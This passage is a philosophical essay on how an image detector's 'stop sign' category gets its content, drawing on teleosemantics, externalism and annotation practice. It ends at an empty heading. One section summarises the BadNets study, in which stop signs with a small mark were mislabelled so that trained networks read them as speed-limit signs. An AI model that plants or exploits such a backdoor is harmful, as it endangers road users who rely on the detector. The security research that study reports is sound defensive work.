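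Millikan's approach requires a consumer, meaning something that uses the score. During training, only the program that adjusts the weights uses it. If that program counts as the consumer, a high score helps it only when the region's label is 1, so the score would mean roughly "an annotator would label this a stop sign". The score would mean something different if the consumer were a braking system. But Millikan requires evolution or learning to have fitted the producer of the score and its consumer to each other, and the brakes usually play no part in training the detector. That requirement might be met if a company trained a camera network and a braking program together.

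### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

All this assumes that training can give a network functions the way evolution gives them to organs, but the two processes clearly differ. Natural selection works on a population in which some variants leave more offspring than others. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a detector's weights, normally works on one network. It calculates from the slope of the loss which small changes to the weights would help, and makes them without first testing whether they improve the results.

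But many teleosemantic theories don't require offspring. Dretske held that conditioning can supply functions. Justin Garson's proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, requires only that some things last longer than others because of what they do, as connections in a brain may. Shea requires only that feedback from past results explain why the system now behaves as it does. As one example, he imagines ALCOVE, a small artificial network, being trained to sort objects into two boxes. Training replaces the weights that lead to wrong sorting and stabilises those that lead to correct sorting, so putting each object in the right box becomes the network's function. A detector's weights have the same kind of history, since training set their values according to how earlier scores compared with the labels.

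Philosophers have discussed this question in more detail for language models. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, list five conditions that theories place on representation. They argue that training a language model meets one of these, which is that the representations emerged from a selective process. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, agree that training is a form of selection and ask what it selects for. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next word or part of a word, which involves nothing outside language. But engineers also tune models on the preferences of human judges. If the judges prefer accurate answers, the tuning favours internal states that track the facts, and the model acquires a further function that does involve the world.

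A detector's immediate function is to match labels. It would also acquire the function of finding stop signs if its annotators played the same role as the judges. But Coelho Mollo and Millière are doubtful about CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with their captions. They see no obvious pressure on its states to track anything beyond what the matching requires. Detector training also matches pictures with something people wrote about them, so the paper's reasoning could support either conclusion. The judges are arguably the closer comparison, because annotators, unlike caption writers, apply a fixed standard to every picture.

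Even if training gives the detector a function, that function might be to find red octagons rather than stop signs, since a detector could acquire either function by selection.

### Recruitment and task functions

Dretske's later account, from 1988, offers one way to be more specific. As Shea describes it, an animal has an internal state that correlates with whether a peanut is on its left or its right. Because of that correlation, learning connects the state to the animal's movements, and the animal comes to reach to the correct side. Learning has given the state a role, and the state represents what it already indicated when it acquired that role.

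Something similar happens when engineers take a network that has learned to recognise colours and shapes from other pictures and train a new stop-sign output on top of it. One internal state already correlates with redness and another with octagonal outlines, and training connects both to the new score. But in the training pictures these states also correlate with stop signs and with a label of 1. Which correlation explains why training connected them to the score depends on why the connection was reinforced. It was reinforced because it lowered the loss, which played the same role as the animal's peanut.

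Dretske had already discussed this kind of problem using ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, which suits them. A bar magnet can draw them upwards and kill them. In that case the magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. In 1986 Dretske suggested that a creature represents the more distant thing, here the sediment, only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect it. A driver who knows American stop signs can learn to recognise Japan's triangles. A detector with frozen weights can't, and one still in training can only if somebody labels the triangles as stop signs.

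Shea thinks that Dretske's account covers too few cases. In many artificial networks, no useful state exists before training, and the correlations develop while the network is learning to use them. His own theory starts from what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions:

- The system produces the outcome robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
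- Evolution, learning or the outcome's contribution to an organism's survival has stabilised it, or someone designed the system to produce it.

On Shea's account, a state represents the condition that most directly explains how the system performs its task functions. The frog's signal correlates with both little black things and flies. The correlation with little black things explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that little black things are usually nutritious, while the correlation with flies explains it without that addition. So the signal represents flies or flying nutritious objects, and Shea doesn't think such a simple system determines which.

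He also proposes a test, as fallible evidence and not a definition. Researchers should look for the correlation that would most improve the system's performance of its task if strengthened and most harm it if weakened. The test can be applied to the detector that fired at 100 stop signs, 5 red octagonal advertisements and 3 round red lamps.

Suppose the task is to find stop signs, so 100 of the detector's 108 firings succeeded. If it had fired only at red octagons, 100 out of 105 firings would have succeeded, or about 95%. If it had fired only at stop signs, all 100 would have succeeded, so the test favours "stop sign". Now suppose the task is to find red octagons. If the detector had fired only at red octagons, it would have been right all 105 times. If it had fired only at stop signs, it would have raised no false alarms but missed the five advertisements, so the test favours "red octagon".

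So the test's result depends on which task we assume. Shea recommends applying the test to the circumstances in which the learning took place, but nearly every red octagon in the training pictures was a stop sign. Anything that strengthened the category's correlation with stop signs there would also have strengthened its correlation with red octagons. His definition lets a designer's intention supply the task, which would favour "stop sign", but then the makers' intention determines what the category refers to, rather than the training.

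### Two features that always occur together

Fodor illustrated the difficulty with a frog in a pond where every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. A frog that snaps at one also snaps at the other, so Fodor concluded that selection can't have favoured snapping at flies over snapping at small, dark, moving things, or the reverse. The supposition is unrealistic for frogs, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, but it is nearly true for a stop-sign detector, because almost every stop sign is a red octagon and almost every red octagon is a stop sign.

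A very small network shows what training does in such a case. A logistic unit has a single output and no layers in between. Let this one have two inputs, *r* for red and *o* for octagonal, each equal to 1 if a region has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The unit has a weight for each input and a constant *b*, called the bias:

*z* = *w*ᵣ*r* + *w*ₒ*o* + *b*

The same formula as before turns *z* into a score *p*. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is the error, *p* − *y*, multiplied by that weight's input:

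slope for *w*ᵣ = (*p* − *y*)*r*

slope for *w*ₒ = (*p* − *y*)*o*

In the training data, both inputs are 1 on every positive example and 0 on every negative one, so the two slopes are identical at every step. If both weights start at 0, they stay equal. If they start at 1 and 0, they differ by 1 throughout training, even if that initial difference arose by chance.

Suppose training ends with both weights at 4 and the bias at −4. A red octagon gets *z* = 4 + 4 − 4 = 4 and a score of 0.98. A blue octagon and a red circle each get *z* = 0 and a score of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.6, this unit fires only at things that are both red and octagonal, but at a threshold of 0.4 it fires at anything that is red or octagonal.

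Now suppose engineers encode redness as 3 instead of 1 and change nothing else. The slope for *w*ᵣ becomes three times as large, so the weight grows from 0 three times as fast. Redness's contribution to *z* is its weight times its input, so it is nine times as large as shape's. If the two contributions still add up to 8, redness supplies 7.2 and octagonal shape 0.8. With the same bias, a red circle now scores 0.96 and a blue octagon 0.04. Encoding octagonal shape, rather than redness, as 3 has the opposite effect.

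| Object | Equal inputs | Red input × 3 | Octagonal input × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red octagon | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Red circle or triangle | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Blue octagon | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Neither red nor octagonal | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only the top and bottom rows describe objects in the training data. The three units classify those objects the same way and fit the labels equally well, with a loss of about 0.02 per example, so feedback from the labels did not favour one unit over another. The units differ on Japan's triangular stop sign and the blue STOP sign on private land because of how the engineers encoded the inputs.

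This matters more for Neander's approach than for Millikan's. On Neander's approach, content depends on the sensitivities that training favoured, so the unit with equal inputs is about red octagons, but the unit with the stronger red input is about something closer to "red". Giving a round red lamp a high score would no longer be much of a mistake for that second unit. On Millikan's approach, content depends on what the user of the score needs, so all three units have the same content, because in each case a high score lowers the loss only when the label is 1.

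Shea's reply to Fodor seems to help. Selection is a causal process, and when two properties always occur together, perhaps only one of them causes the selection. Catching flies helped frogs survive because flies are nourishing, not because they are small and dark. For a detector, the corresponding question is which property of the objects lowered the loss. Redness and octagonal shape raised the score, but a high score lowered the loss only because an annotator had entered a 1 as the label. The label therefore plays the role for the detector that nourishment plays for the frog. But a fly nourishes a frog whatever anyone thinks of it, whereas a high score for a stop sign lowers the loss only if somebody has labelled it as a stop sign.

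Real training collections contain exceptions, which can have a large effect. When the unit with equal inputs scores a blue octagon at 0.5 and the label is 0, the error is 0.5, compared with only about 0.02 for an ordinary stop sign. One blue octagon therefore changes the shape weight about 28 times as much as one more ordinary sign does. The weight goes up if the annotator counts the blue sign as a stop sign and down if not. This unit can't learn to tell a restaurant's board from a stop sign, even when the board is labelled 0, because both inputs are the same for the two. A real network could learn to use the lettering. Only experiments can show how real detectors weigh colour, shape and lettering.

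### Does the best explanation favour stop signs?

In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga tries to remove this kind of indeterminacy by looking at how the competing properties are related. Dragonflies have neurons that respond to small moving targets and steer the insect towards them. If dragonflies had eaten only mosquitoes, their prey would have been small, winged and nutritious, as well as being mosquitoes. Being a mosquito explains why a thing is small, winged and nutritious, but being small doesn't explain why it has wings or is good to eat. Artiga's rule is that a state represents the property that best explains why the others occur together, so the neurons would represent mosquitoes.

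The rule appears to favour stop signs. In American training pictures, the relevant objects are red, octagonal, marked with the word STOP and placed at junctions. Being a stop sign explains all four features, because the authorities put stop signs where they want drivers to stop, and regulations dictate the colour, shape and lettering. Redness doesn't explain the octagonal shape, and neither explains the lettering.

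Artiga's account also works well for foreign designs. He admits that real dragonflies eat aphids and leafhoppers as well as mosquitoes. None of these explains the presence of the others, so he accepts that the neurons represent something like "mosquito or aphid or leafhopper". A worldwide collection of stop signs needn't lead to such a list, because the purpose of making drivers stop, together with each country's rules, explains both the American octagon and the Japanese triangle.

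But Artiga considers only properties that figure in the explanation of how the user of the signal succeeded. If that user is the training program, the explanation may only need to mention that the objects were red and octagonal and that annotators labeled them 1. Being a stop sign would then not be a candidate. Neither redness nor octagonal shape explains the other, so the rule would keep both, and the category would refer to things that are red and octagonal.

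The choice of properties to explain also affects the sense in which the category refers to stop signs. A sign lying in a road crew's truck is red and octagonal and has STOP written on it because a factory made it to the official specification. If these are the only properties to explain, "made to the specification" explains all of them, so the category includes the sign in the truck but not Japan's triangular stop sign. If standing at a junction is also on the list, "put up to make drivers stop" explains more. It would be strange if the category's content depended on whether the list included that one property.

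Shea objects to this whole approach with the example of another frog. It lays its eggs in small pools of water, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants, and it finds the pools by the look, smell and usual location of the plants. The best explanation of why these features occur together is that they are features of a pitcher plant. But the eggs need water, and a frog that laid them in a pool somewhere else would not have made a mistake. Shea concludes that the frog represents water.

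One can build the same case for a detector. Suppose a paint company wants to count red octagonal boards of any kind, and all the boards in its training pictures happen to be stop signs. "Stop sign" still best explains why red and octagonal go together in those pictures, but the company has no interest in stop signs as such. Artiga could answer that "stop sign" isn't among the properties that explain success for this company, and this seems right. But a carmaker could use the same pictures, and the explanatory relations among the signs' properties would be the same, so whatever makes the two detectors differ must lie in what people wanted from them.

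### A detector whose weights arose by chance

Theories that base content on history face a well-known objection. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that an accident in a swamp produced an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, talks as Davidson did, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But neither evolution nor learning has shaped Swampman, so on the standard versions of teleosemantics his states have no functions and he has no thoughts about anything, which many people find hard to believe.

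Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a language model with the same problem. In a version of their case adapted to stop signs, somebody fills a network with random weights that happen to match those of a trained stop-sign detector exactly. The two networks give every picture the same score, including 0.92 for the restaurant's board. If content requires a history of selection, the random network represents nothing, so only the trained one can be misrepresenting the board.

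There is a fairly good argument for accepting this. Shea imagines two monkeys that lightning has just created in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. He sees no basis for saying that one gets it right and the other gets it wrong before either has eaten or learned anything. Similarly, chance could produce one network that fires at stop signs and another that fires at a jumble of letterboxes and tree stumps. The first would look like the successful one because people have a use for it, but nothing in its own past would make it successful.

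The conclusion is also easier to accept for a detector than for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy links much of the resistance to this conclusion with consciousness. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that already looks like a state with content. We have no similar reason to insist that a detector's states have content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief further training would begin to give the chance detector the functions it lacks. But its scores already match the labels closely, so the errors would be tiny and further training would hardly change the weights. Oddly, the detector would go from representing nothing to representing something while behaving almost exactly as before. Defenders of historical theories have to accept this, and they can, since they hold that content doesn't depend on present behaviour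 alone.

Another of their cases is a model that has the same weights as its twin but was trained differently. This would take a second extraordinary coincidence for a language model, but it could happen under ordinary circumstances with stop-sign detectors. If all the stop signs in the training pictures are red octagons, and all the red octagons are stop signs, a company that tells its annotators to mark stop signs ends up with the same detector as one that starts from the same weights and tells its annotators to mark red octagons. If the two companies' categories nevertheless refer to different things, the difference must come from the instructions.

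## Does the label "stop sign" bring its ordinary meaning with it?

If two companies' identical detectors can refer to different things because their annotators were given different instructions, then what a category refers to depends partly on facts outside the detector. This is externalism, a leading view of how people's words and thoughts get their content. For a detector, the important outside fact may be that its annotators used the English words "stop sign", which already had a meaning.

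### Meaning more than one can recognise

The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), he explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Some people can tell elms from beeches, or gold from imitations, and everyone else who uses the words relies on those people.

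Putnam thought that some words, such as "chair", involve no division of linguistic labour. "Stop sign" involves some. Almost any American driver can recognise an ordinary stop sign, but it might take a traffic engineer or a lawyer to say whether a blue STOP sign on a gated estate counts.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made a similar argument about thoughts. A patient has many true beliefs about his arthritis but falsely believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors and dictionaries also apply "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. In that community the word doesn't mean arthritis, so the man has no beliefs about arthritis. Nothing inside him has changed, so the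 difference in his beliefs must come from the people around him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* calls the view that such contents depend on the norms of a person's social environment "social externalism".

Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names in *Naming and Necessity*. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from person to person. Someone at the far end of the chain can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing only that he is a famous physicist. Each speaker must intend to refer to the same person as the speaker they got the name from. Somebody who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has started a new chain.

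The two companies resemble Burge's two communities, since their networks are the same but the people around the networks differ. But Burge's patient speaks a language and accepts correction, and Kripke's speakers have intentions. It isn't obvious that any of this is true of a detector.

### From SmartCredit to stop signs

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, adapt externalism to systems of this kind. Their main example is an imaginary program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a score of 550, so her bank turns her down. Lucie asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a network with about 150,000 weighted connections, which doesn't answer her question. It then explains that programmers trained SmartCredit on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, adjusting its weights to bring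 its outputs closer to the assessors' scores. The same program might have evaluated people's political affiliations if the programmers had trained it on other data.

Cappelen and Dever think the history of the weights explains the number's meaning better than the weights do. But Kripke's theory doesn't apply to SmartCredit without changes, because SmartCredit has never pointed at high-risk borrowers or described them, and it doesn't intend to use a term as anyone else does. Cappelen and Dever reply that these are features of how humans happen to refer, and they look for a more abstract pattern that humans and machines could share. They replace Kripke's naming event, which ties a word to something in the world, with training. People label the cases "high risk" or "low risk", a scoring function favours outputs that match the labels, and the weights change accordingly. They say this process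 anchors SmartCredit's output to the property of being high risk.

The same account of a stop-sign detector has four steps:

1. Road users and authorities call certain devices "stop signs", and the annotators learn the words from other speakers.
2. A company asks the annotators to mark stop signs. They apply the words to regions of pictures, intending to use them in the ordinary way.
3. Software records each mark as a label of 1.
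4. Training adjusts the weights until high scores coincide with labels of 1, which anchors the category to stop signs.

The first two steps fit Kripke's theory well because they involve only people. The third is harder to fit because the words are gone and only the 1 remains. The account therefore works only if the annotators' intention can determine the content of a state that has no other intentions behind it.

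Cappelen and Dever recognize that their account needs more detail here. They imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels three people "high risk" by mistake. They then contrast two rules, one that anchors the output to the property that all the cases with the same label in fact share, and one that anchors it to the property the labeller intends to indicate. The table applies both rules to three possible training collections, each with 1,000 regions labelled 1.

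| Regions labelled 1 | What they all share | What the annotators intended |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary stop signs | being a stop sign; being a red octagon | stop sign |
| 996 ordinary stop signs and 4 restaurant boards | being a red octagon | stop sign |
| 996 ordinary stop signs and 4 Japanese triangular ones | being a stop sign; being red | stop sign |

The shared-property rule gives the wrong kind of answer because four careless labels would make the category refer to red octagons, even though four pictures in a thousand might hardly change the weights. Putnam's account of pointing suggests a better way to treat mistakes. If he points at a glass of gin, thinking it is water, and says "this is called water", he doesn't intend anyone to accept that as a definition. Likewise, an annotator who mistakes a restaurant's board for a stop sign doesn't intend to extend the term to restaurant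 boards.

Even without mistakes, the shared-property rule doesn't single out one of the candidates in the first row. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem. Someone who points at an echidna to explain a word is also pointing at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. Many philosophers conclude that the speaker must have some true description in mind, such as "that species of animal". Annotators have such a description in mind because they know they are marking a kind of traffic sign. The rule based on intention therefore favours "stop sign" even where every stop sign is a red octagon.

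The label's ordinary meaning also gives a plausible answer to whether the category includes Japan's triangular stop sign. Putnam argued that "pencil" applies to whatever has the same nature as the normal local pencils, even if people are badly wrong about what that nature is. If a stop sign's nature is its legal function, the term covers the triangular sign even when the American annotators using it have never seen one. But if they use "stop sign" to mean the American design, the term doesn't cover the triangular sign, and we couldn't learn which they mean from anything about the detector.

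### The printed word and the state behind it

When a detector draws a box and prints "stop sign 0.93" beside it, the printed words have their ordinary English meaning. If the box surrounds a restaurant's sign, the caption is false, and a person who relies on it will be misled. This is true whatever the network's internal state is about.

The words a detector prints usually come from a list that pairs each category's number with a name. Anyone can edit this list without changing the weights. If somebody replaced "stop sign" with "giraffe", the program would print "giraffe 0.93" when shown a stop sign. In a dialogue in their book, Cappelen and Dever use a similar case against the suggestion that an AI system's output means whatever its programmer wants it to mean. A perverse programmer makes a program that screens moles for cancer print "Subject is guilty of second degree murder". The sentence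 is about guilt, but the program's training history still makes it a medical detector. They also describe a StopSignDetector that only blinks a red light. Its programmer might privately decide that the blinking means a giraffe is present, but that would not make the program a very bad giraffe detector.

The name in the detector's category list doesn't give its internal state its content. If the words "stop sign" matter to that state, they matter because annotators used them during training. If the detector's makers later renamed the category or showed its output as a light, the detector would still have been trained on images in which annotators marked stop signs.

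### Does a detector use our language?

The philosopher Patrick Butlin has argued that chatbots could share human concepts because they use human language. His example is a medical chatbot that asks about symptoms and recommends treatment. It has never had a headache, but Burge's patient could think about arthritis without fully understanding it. Butlin thinks that what a system represents depends on its function. The chatbot's function is to find out what is wrong with people, and representing skin and rashes would help it do this. By contrast, he argues that GPT-3, a language model whose only function was to continue text, represented words and not the things they stand for.

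Butlin then describes three ways in which a word's public meaning might give a chatbot's concept its content. The first is deference, which requires the chatbot to be disposed to follow the usage of people who know better. It has this disposition if, for example, it calls a felt-tip pen mark a tattoo and changes how it uses the word when the user corrects it. The second is that the chatbot automatically treats its concept of shingles as being about whatever the word "shingles" is about. The third is that it learns about the world from what people tell it, so that its internal symbol for headaches occurs when users say they have a headache.

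An ordinary stop-sign detector fits the second of these poorly, because it never receives the word. Systems that search a picture for whatever phrase a user types are better candidates. The third fits the detector during training, when labels recorded what the annotators saw. But training on those labels made the detector's score correlate with red octagons as well as with stop signs, so the labels don't determine which of the two the score refers to.

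Deference is the most interesting comparison, because training does correct the detector. When it gives a restaurant's board a score of 0.92 and the label is 0, the weights change. But they would change in response to any label. If a clerk loaded a file in which the annotators had marked letterboxes, training would move the weights towards letterboxes just as readily. Burge's patient gives up his belief because he takes his doctor to know what arthritis is. Here the company, not the detector, has the corresponding attitude, since it would throw the file away once it noticed the mistake. After training, the weights are frozen and labels no longer correct the detector, so even the resemblance to deference disappears.

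Another difference is in what a user of a word has to know. Putnam held that speakers must know something about typical tigers to have acquired the word "tiger", so someone who points at a snowball and asks whether it is a tiger hasn't acquired it. Putnam himself knew that elms were trees but couldn't pick one out. The detector can pick out typical stop signs very well but has no information about drivers, laws or junctions beyond what helps it do so, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it has the concept of a stop sign.

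The detector's output could still be about stop signs. Printed words have no concepts and can't defer to anyone, but they have meaning because of how people use them. The detector's state might get its content from people in a similar way. Butlin's mechanisms matter for the more demanding question of whether a machine understands a word.

### What annotators would label

If the content comes from annotators, perhaps the category refers to whatever they would label a stop sign. A clear advantage of this reading is that the labels affected training directly, while the legal status of the signs affected it only through the labels. Annotators work from pictures, so if a film crew puts a perfect copy of a stop sign on a street corner, an annotator who sees a photograph of it will label it a stop sign, although no authority put it there.

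To apply the reading, we need to know how annotators treat difficult objects, which is surprisingly hard to find out. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, describe one of the best-known public collections, which has 328,000 images and a category for stop signs. They chose everyday categories that a four-year-old would easily recognise, and found candidates partly by asking children aged four to eight to name the objects around them. This suggests that COCO's "stop sign" follows everyday speech rather than traffic law. It doesn't tell us what to do with a toy stop sign, a drawing of one or one printed on clothing, since a child will happily call a toy dog a dog.

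COCO's creators never released its written instructions, which might have settled this. In *Thinking Like an Annotator*, Chang, Ferroni and colleagues (2023) report that they tried and failed to obtain the instructions for COCO and other major collections. They note that many apparent labelling errors in public collections result from the instructions. For example, one collection's instructions excluded vehicles outside the drivable area. Similar instructions could leave a stop sign in a road crew's truck unlabelled, even if every annotator thought it was a stop sign.

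Chang and colleagues also built a program that infers labelling instructions from a labelled collection, in the form of example pictures with short descriptions. People who compared its instructions with the originals for another collection, NuImages, preferred the program's version 44% of the time. But its instructions include no pictures of things that annotators should leave unmarked. Example pictures of stop signs alone would fit "red octagon" just as well, unless the description ruled it out.

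What annotators would label also depends on how a project combines their answers. In COCO's first stage, eight workers looked at each image and dragged an icon onto one example of each category they found. A category counted as present if any of the eight marked it. Suppose that each worker, independently, has a 5% chance of marking the restaurant's board as a stop sign. The chance that at least one of them does so is

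1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.34

If COCO had required at least five of the eight workers to agree, the chance would have been about 1 in 65,000. The workers would have had the same dispositions in both cases.

COCO also checked its workers' answers. A worker who later had to trace the object's outline could report that the image contained no such object, which removed the false positive. Lin and colleagues also compared the crowd with experts, taking the experts' majority vote as the truth, but they rated individual workers against the combined answers of all the other workers. These checks make sense if the workers are trying to find stop signs and sometimes fail, but would be hard to understand if a stop sign were, by definition, anything that a worker marks.

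A defender of the annotator reading can say that the category covers what annotators would label after careful thought. Annotation projects do involve such thought. Chang and colleagues describe how annotators take confusing cases back to the people who run the collection, who then revise the instructions. But the defender has to specify how much the annotators know. If they know only what is in the picture, the category includes the film crew's copy. If they also know who put the sign up and why, and have been told to mark stop signs, they will mark all and only the stop signs, and the annotator reading no longer differs from the "stop sign" reading.

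The annotator reading is clearly right for some categories. If a company trains a program to find pictures that people consider funny, people's judgements determine which pictures belong in the category. But annotators who mark stop signs are trying to report something that doesn't depend on their judgement, so their labels are better seen as evidence of what belongs in the category than as its definition.

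### When somebody tampers with the labels

Someone who supplies labels may make them wrong on purpose. *BadNets* (2017), a computer security study, tested the effects of such tampering. In one experiment, the training pictures included stop signs with a small added mark and the false label "speed-limit sign". The resulting detectors recognised between 88% and 90% of unmarked stop signs, compared with 90% for a detector trained without the false labels. But they classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

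In its error rates for marked images, the study counts an output as correct if it matches the false label, so a low error rate means that the attack succeeded. Yet the study also calls these outputs misclassifications. They are correct by the tamperer's labels but wrong by the ordinary meaning of "stop sign".

If a category referred to whatever its labelled pictures actually share, the tamperer would have changed what the category refers to. The "speed-limit sign" category would cover both speed-limit signs and marked stop signs, and the detector would be working perfectly. The annotator reading has the same consequence if the tamperer counts as an annotator. One could exclude the tamperer as dishonest, but that requires asking what the labels were supposed to indicate.

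The rule based on intention handles the case better. The tamperer wants "speed-limit sign" to keep its usual meaning, since the attack is dangerous only because users will take the output to mean that there is a speed-limit sign. A liar likewise relies on listeners to understand words in the usual way. Honest annotators and the tamperer therefore use the term with the same meaning, and the detector's output is a mistake. If a company had openly decided to group marked stop signs with speed-limit signs for its own purposes, it could have produced the same labels and weights, and the output would have been correct.

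The effects of false labels can also persist after retraining. *BadNets* describes a second user who takes an American network of this kind and retrains its last layers on honestly labelled Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 75% of unmarked signs correctly but only 62% of marked ones. A network trained only on honestly labelled signs scored 73% and 70%. The second user did not intend the marks to make any difference, so the extra failures are errors under the intention rule, even though they were caused by labels that user never saw.

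### Evidence, knowledge and the choice of reading

One might avoid the question by treating the detector's firing as evidence of a stop sign, as wet pavement is evidence of rain, without giving it any content. Cappelen and Dever take this view seriously but doubt that it is simpler. Training shows only that the detector responds to some property that most of the positive pictures have and most of the negative ones lack, and they ask why anyone should expect that property to go along with stop signs in new pictures. Tests on pictures kept out of training give a better reason to expect this than they allow, at least for similar roads. They are right, though, that the evidence view needs its own account of reliability. Also, on this view, a firing at a restaurant's board can be misleading but not false.

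Cappelen and Dever propose a further principle for choosing between theories of content, adapted from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. They argue that we attribute content to AI systems to learn from them, so we should prefer the theory that gives us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. They use this principle to compare ways of anchoring SmartCredit that would give its output different contents, and find that the best choice can depend on who applies for loans and what the bank plans to do with the output.

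The principle does not give a single answer for the detector that fired at 100 stop signs, 5 red octagonal advertisements and 3 round red lamps. A driver who took every firing to mean "stop sign" would have 100 true beliefs, compared with 105 for "red octagon" and 108 for "stop sign, red octagonal advertisement or round red lamp". But the last reading would tell a driver little of use at a junction, and a driver who knows that there is a stop sign can infer it anyway. Cappelen and Dever don't say how to weigh a few more true beliefs against more informative ones. A driver deciding whether to brake would prefer the "stop sign" reading, while the paint company that wanted to count red octagonal boards would prefer "red octagon", even for the same detector.

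## Do the detector's use and later corrections decide what it refers to?

A driver and a paint company can use the same detector for different purposes, and perhaps that is enough to make its category refer to different things. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of a thermostat, in which a bent metal strip measures temperature. The strip has that function because somebody put it there for that purpose. If people began to use the thermostat for something else, the strip would seem to lose that function.

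### Deployment functions

A 2026 conference paper, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, develops this idea for AI systems. A thing's etiological functions come from its history, as a detector's might come from its training. The paper proposes replacing them with deployment functions, which come from people's purposes. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design it, deploy it or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if engineers trained it only to predict the next word.

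This definition covers whole systems. A network's parts, such as the stop-sign score or a unit in an earlier layer, are harder to deal with because nobody designed them individually. Training sets the weights, and engineers often don't know what a given unit does. Hurshman, in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), argues that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work.

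The conference paper replies that an intention can give a part its function indirectly. A part has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F, regardless of what the engineers know about it. The paper's analogy is Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these plates, but the paper argues that forming them was the minerals' function because the Romans wanted their concrete to withstand the sea.

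Someone on Hurshman's side could answer that the minerals merely caused the concrete to last. But if a batch without the plates had crumbled in a harbour, a builder who found out why would say that something was wrong with the batch, and it would be wrong only by the standard of the Romans' purpose. In any case, Hurshman's objection is weaker against the stop-sign score than against the units behind it. Engineers know what they want the score to do, since they paired it with a label and connected it to the rest of the car.

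Deployment functions also allow for error. If a state has the function of carrying information about stop signs but occurs in front of a restaurant's board, it fails to make its contribution, so it misrepresents. The conference paper contrasts this with Cummins's account of functions, in which a part that stops making its usual contribution merely has a different causal role. Because deployment functions don't depend on training history, a detector whose weights arose by chance acquires them as soon as a carmaker installs it.

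The paper's main argument against relying on training history is that it suits researchers' aims less well. Researchers say what a network's internal states represent in order to predict failures, reduce bad behaviour and build more useful models, so they want to know how a part contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from what training rewarded. This seems right for a researcher explaining why a car braked outside a restaurant. History is still a good guide to failures, since anyone who knows that the training data contained no triangular stop signs can predict failures in Japan. But a defender of deployment functions can treat that history as evidence of how the detector will behave, without holding that it determines what the category refers to.

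### One set of weights, three uses

Suppose three customers install identical copies of the detector. A carmaker uses it to make cars stop where the law requires. A town uses it to list the stop signs it has to maintain. A graphic designer uses it to search photographs for red octagons. The table shows how the same behaviour would serve each customer.

| What the detector does | Driving a car | Listing street furniture | Finding red octagons |
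|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at a stop sign facing the car | useful | useful | useful |
| Fires at a stop sign meant for a side road | false alarm | useful | useful |
| Fires at the restaurant's octagonal board | false alarm | false alarm | useful |
| Fires at a real stop sign lying in a truck | false alarm | false alarm | useful |
| Doesn't fire at Japan's triangular stop sign | miss | miss | correct |

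Suppose 20 of the 100 stop signs in the earlier month of driving were meant for side roads. Then the car would have had to stop for 80 of the detector's 108 firings (74%). The town could use 100 of them (93%), and the graphic designer, who also wants the five advertisements, could use 105 (97%).

The car's copy of the category need not mean "stop here", although the car's column might suggest that it does. A car can have another program that works out which road a sign applies to, and therefore whether the sign matters. The score's function is then to find stop signs, which is narrower than the whole car's function of stopping where the law requires.

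Dividing the work differently could also undermine the "stop sign" reading. If the carmaker adds a reliable map of official signs, and the car ignores any detection that doesn't match a stop sign on the map, firing at the restaurant's board does no harm. Perhaps the score's function is then only to find red octagons, while the map picks out the stop signs, even though the weights and the car's purpose haven't changed. The concrete analogy also favours a narrow description. The minerals' function was to form plates, which helped the concrete survive the sea. By the same reasoning, the score's function would be to respond to red octagons, which helps the car stop.

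Shea's test may help to choose between these descriptions. The test is to find which correlation would help most with a task if it were stronger, and the detector's deployment function supplies the task. This favours "stop sign" for a car without the map and "red octagon" for the graphic designer's copy. In the car with the map, a stronger correlation with stop signs would help no more than one with red octagons, so the test doesn't decide between them.

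In a car that drives only in Japan, where stop signs are triangular, the score might never help the car stop at a sign. Read strictly, the definition of a part's function then gives the score no function, so its failure to respond to triangular signs isn't a malfunction, even though the car is plainly failing at its job. To close this gap, a defender of the definition would have to count the contribution the score makes in other countries, or would make on the roads its makers planned for.

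### When makers, owners and users disagree

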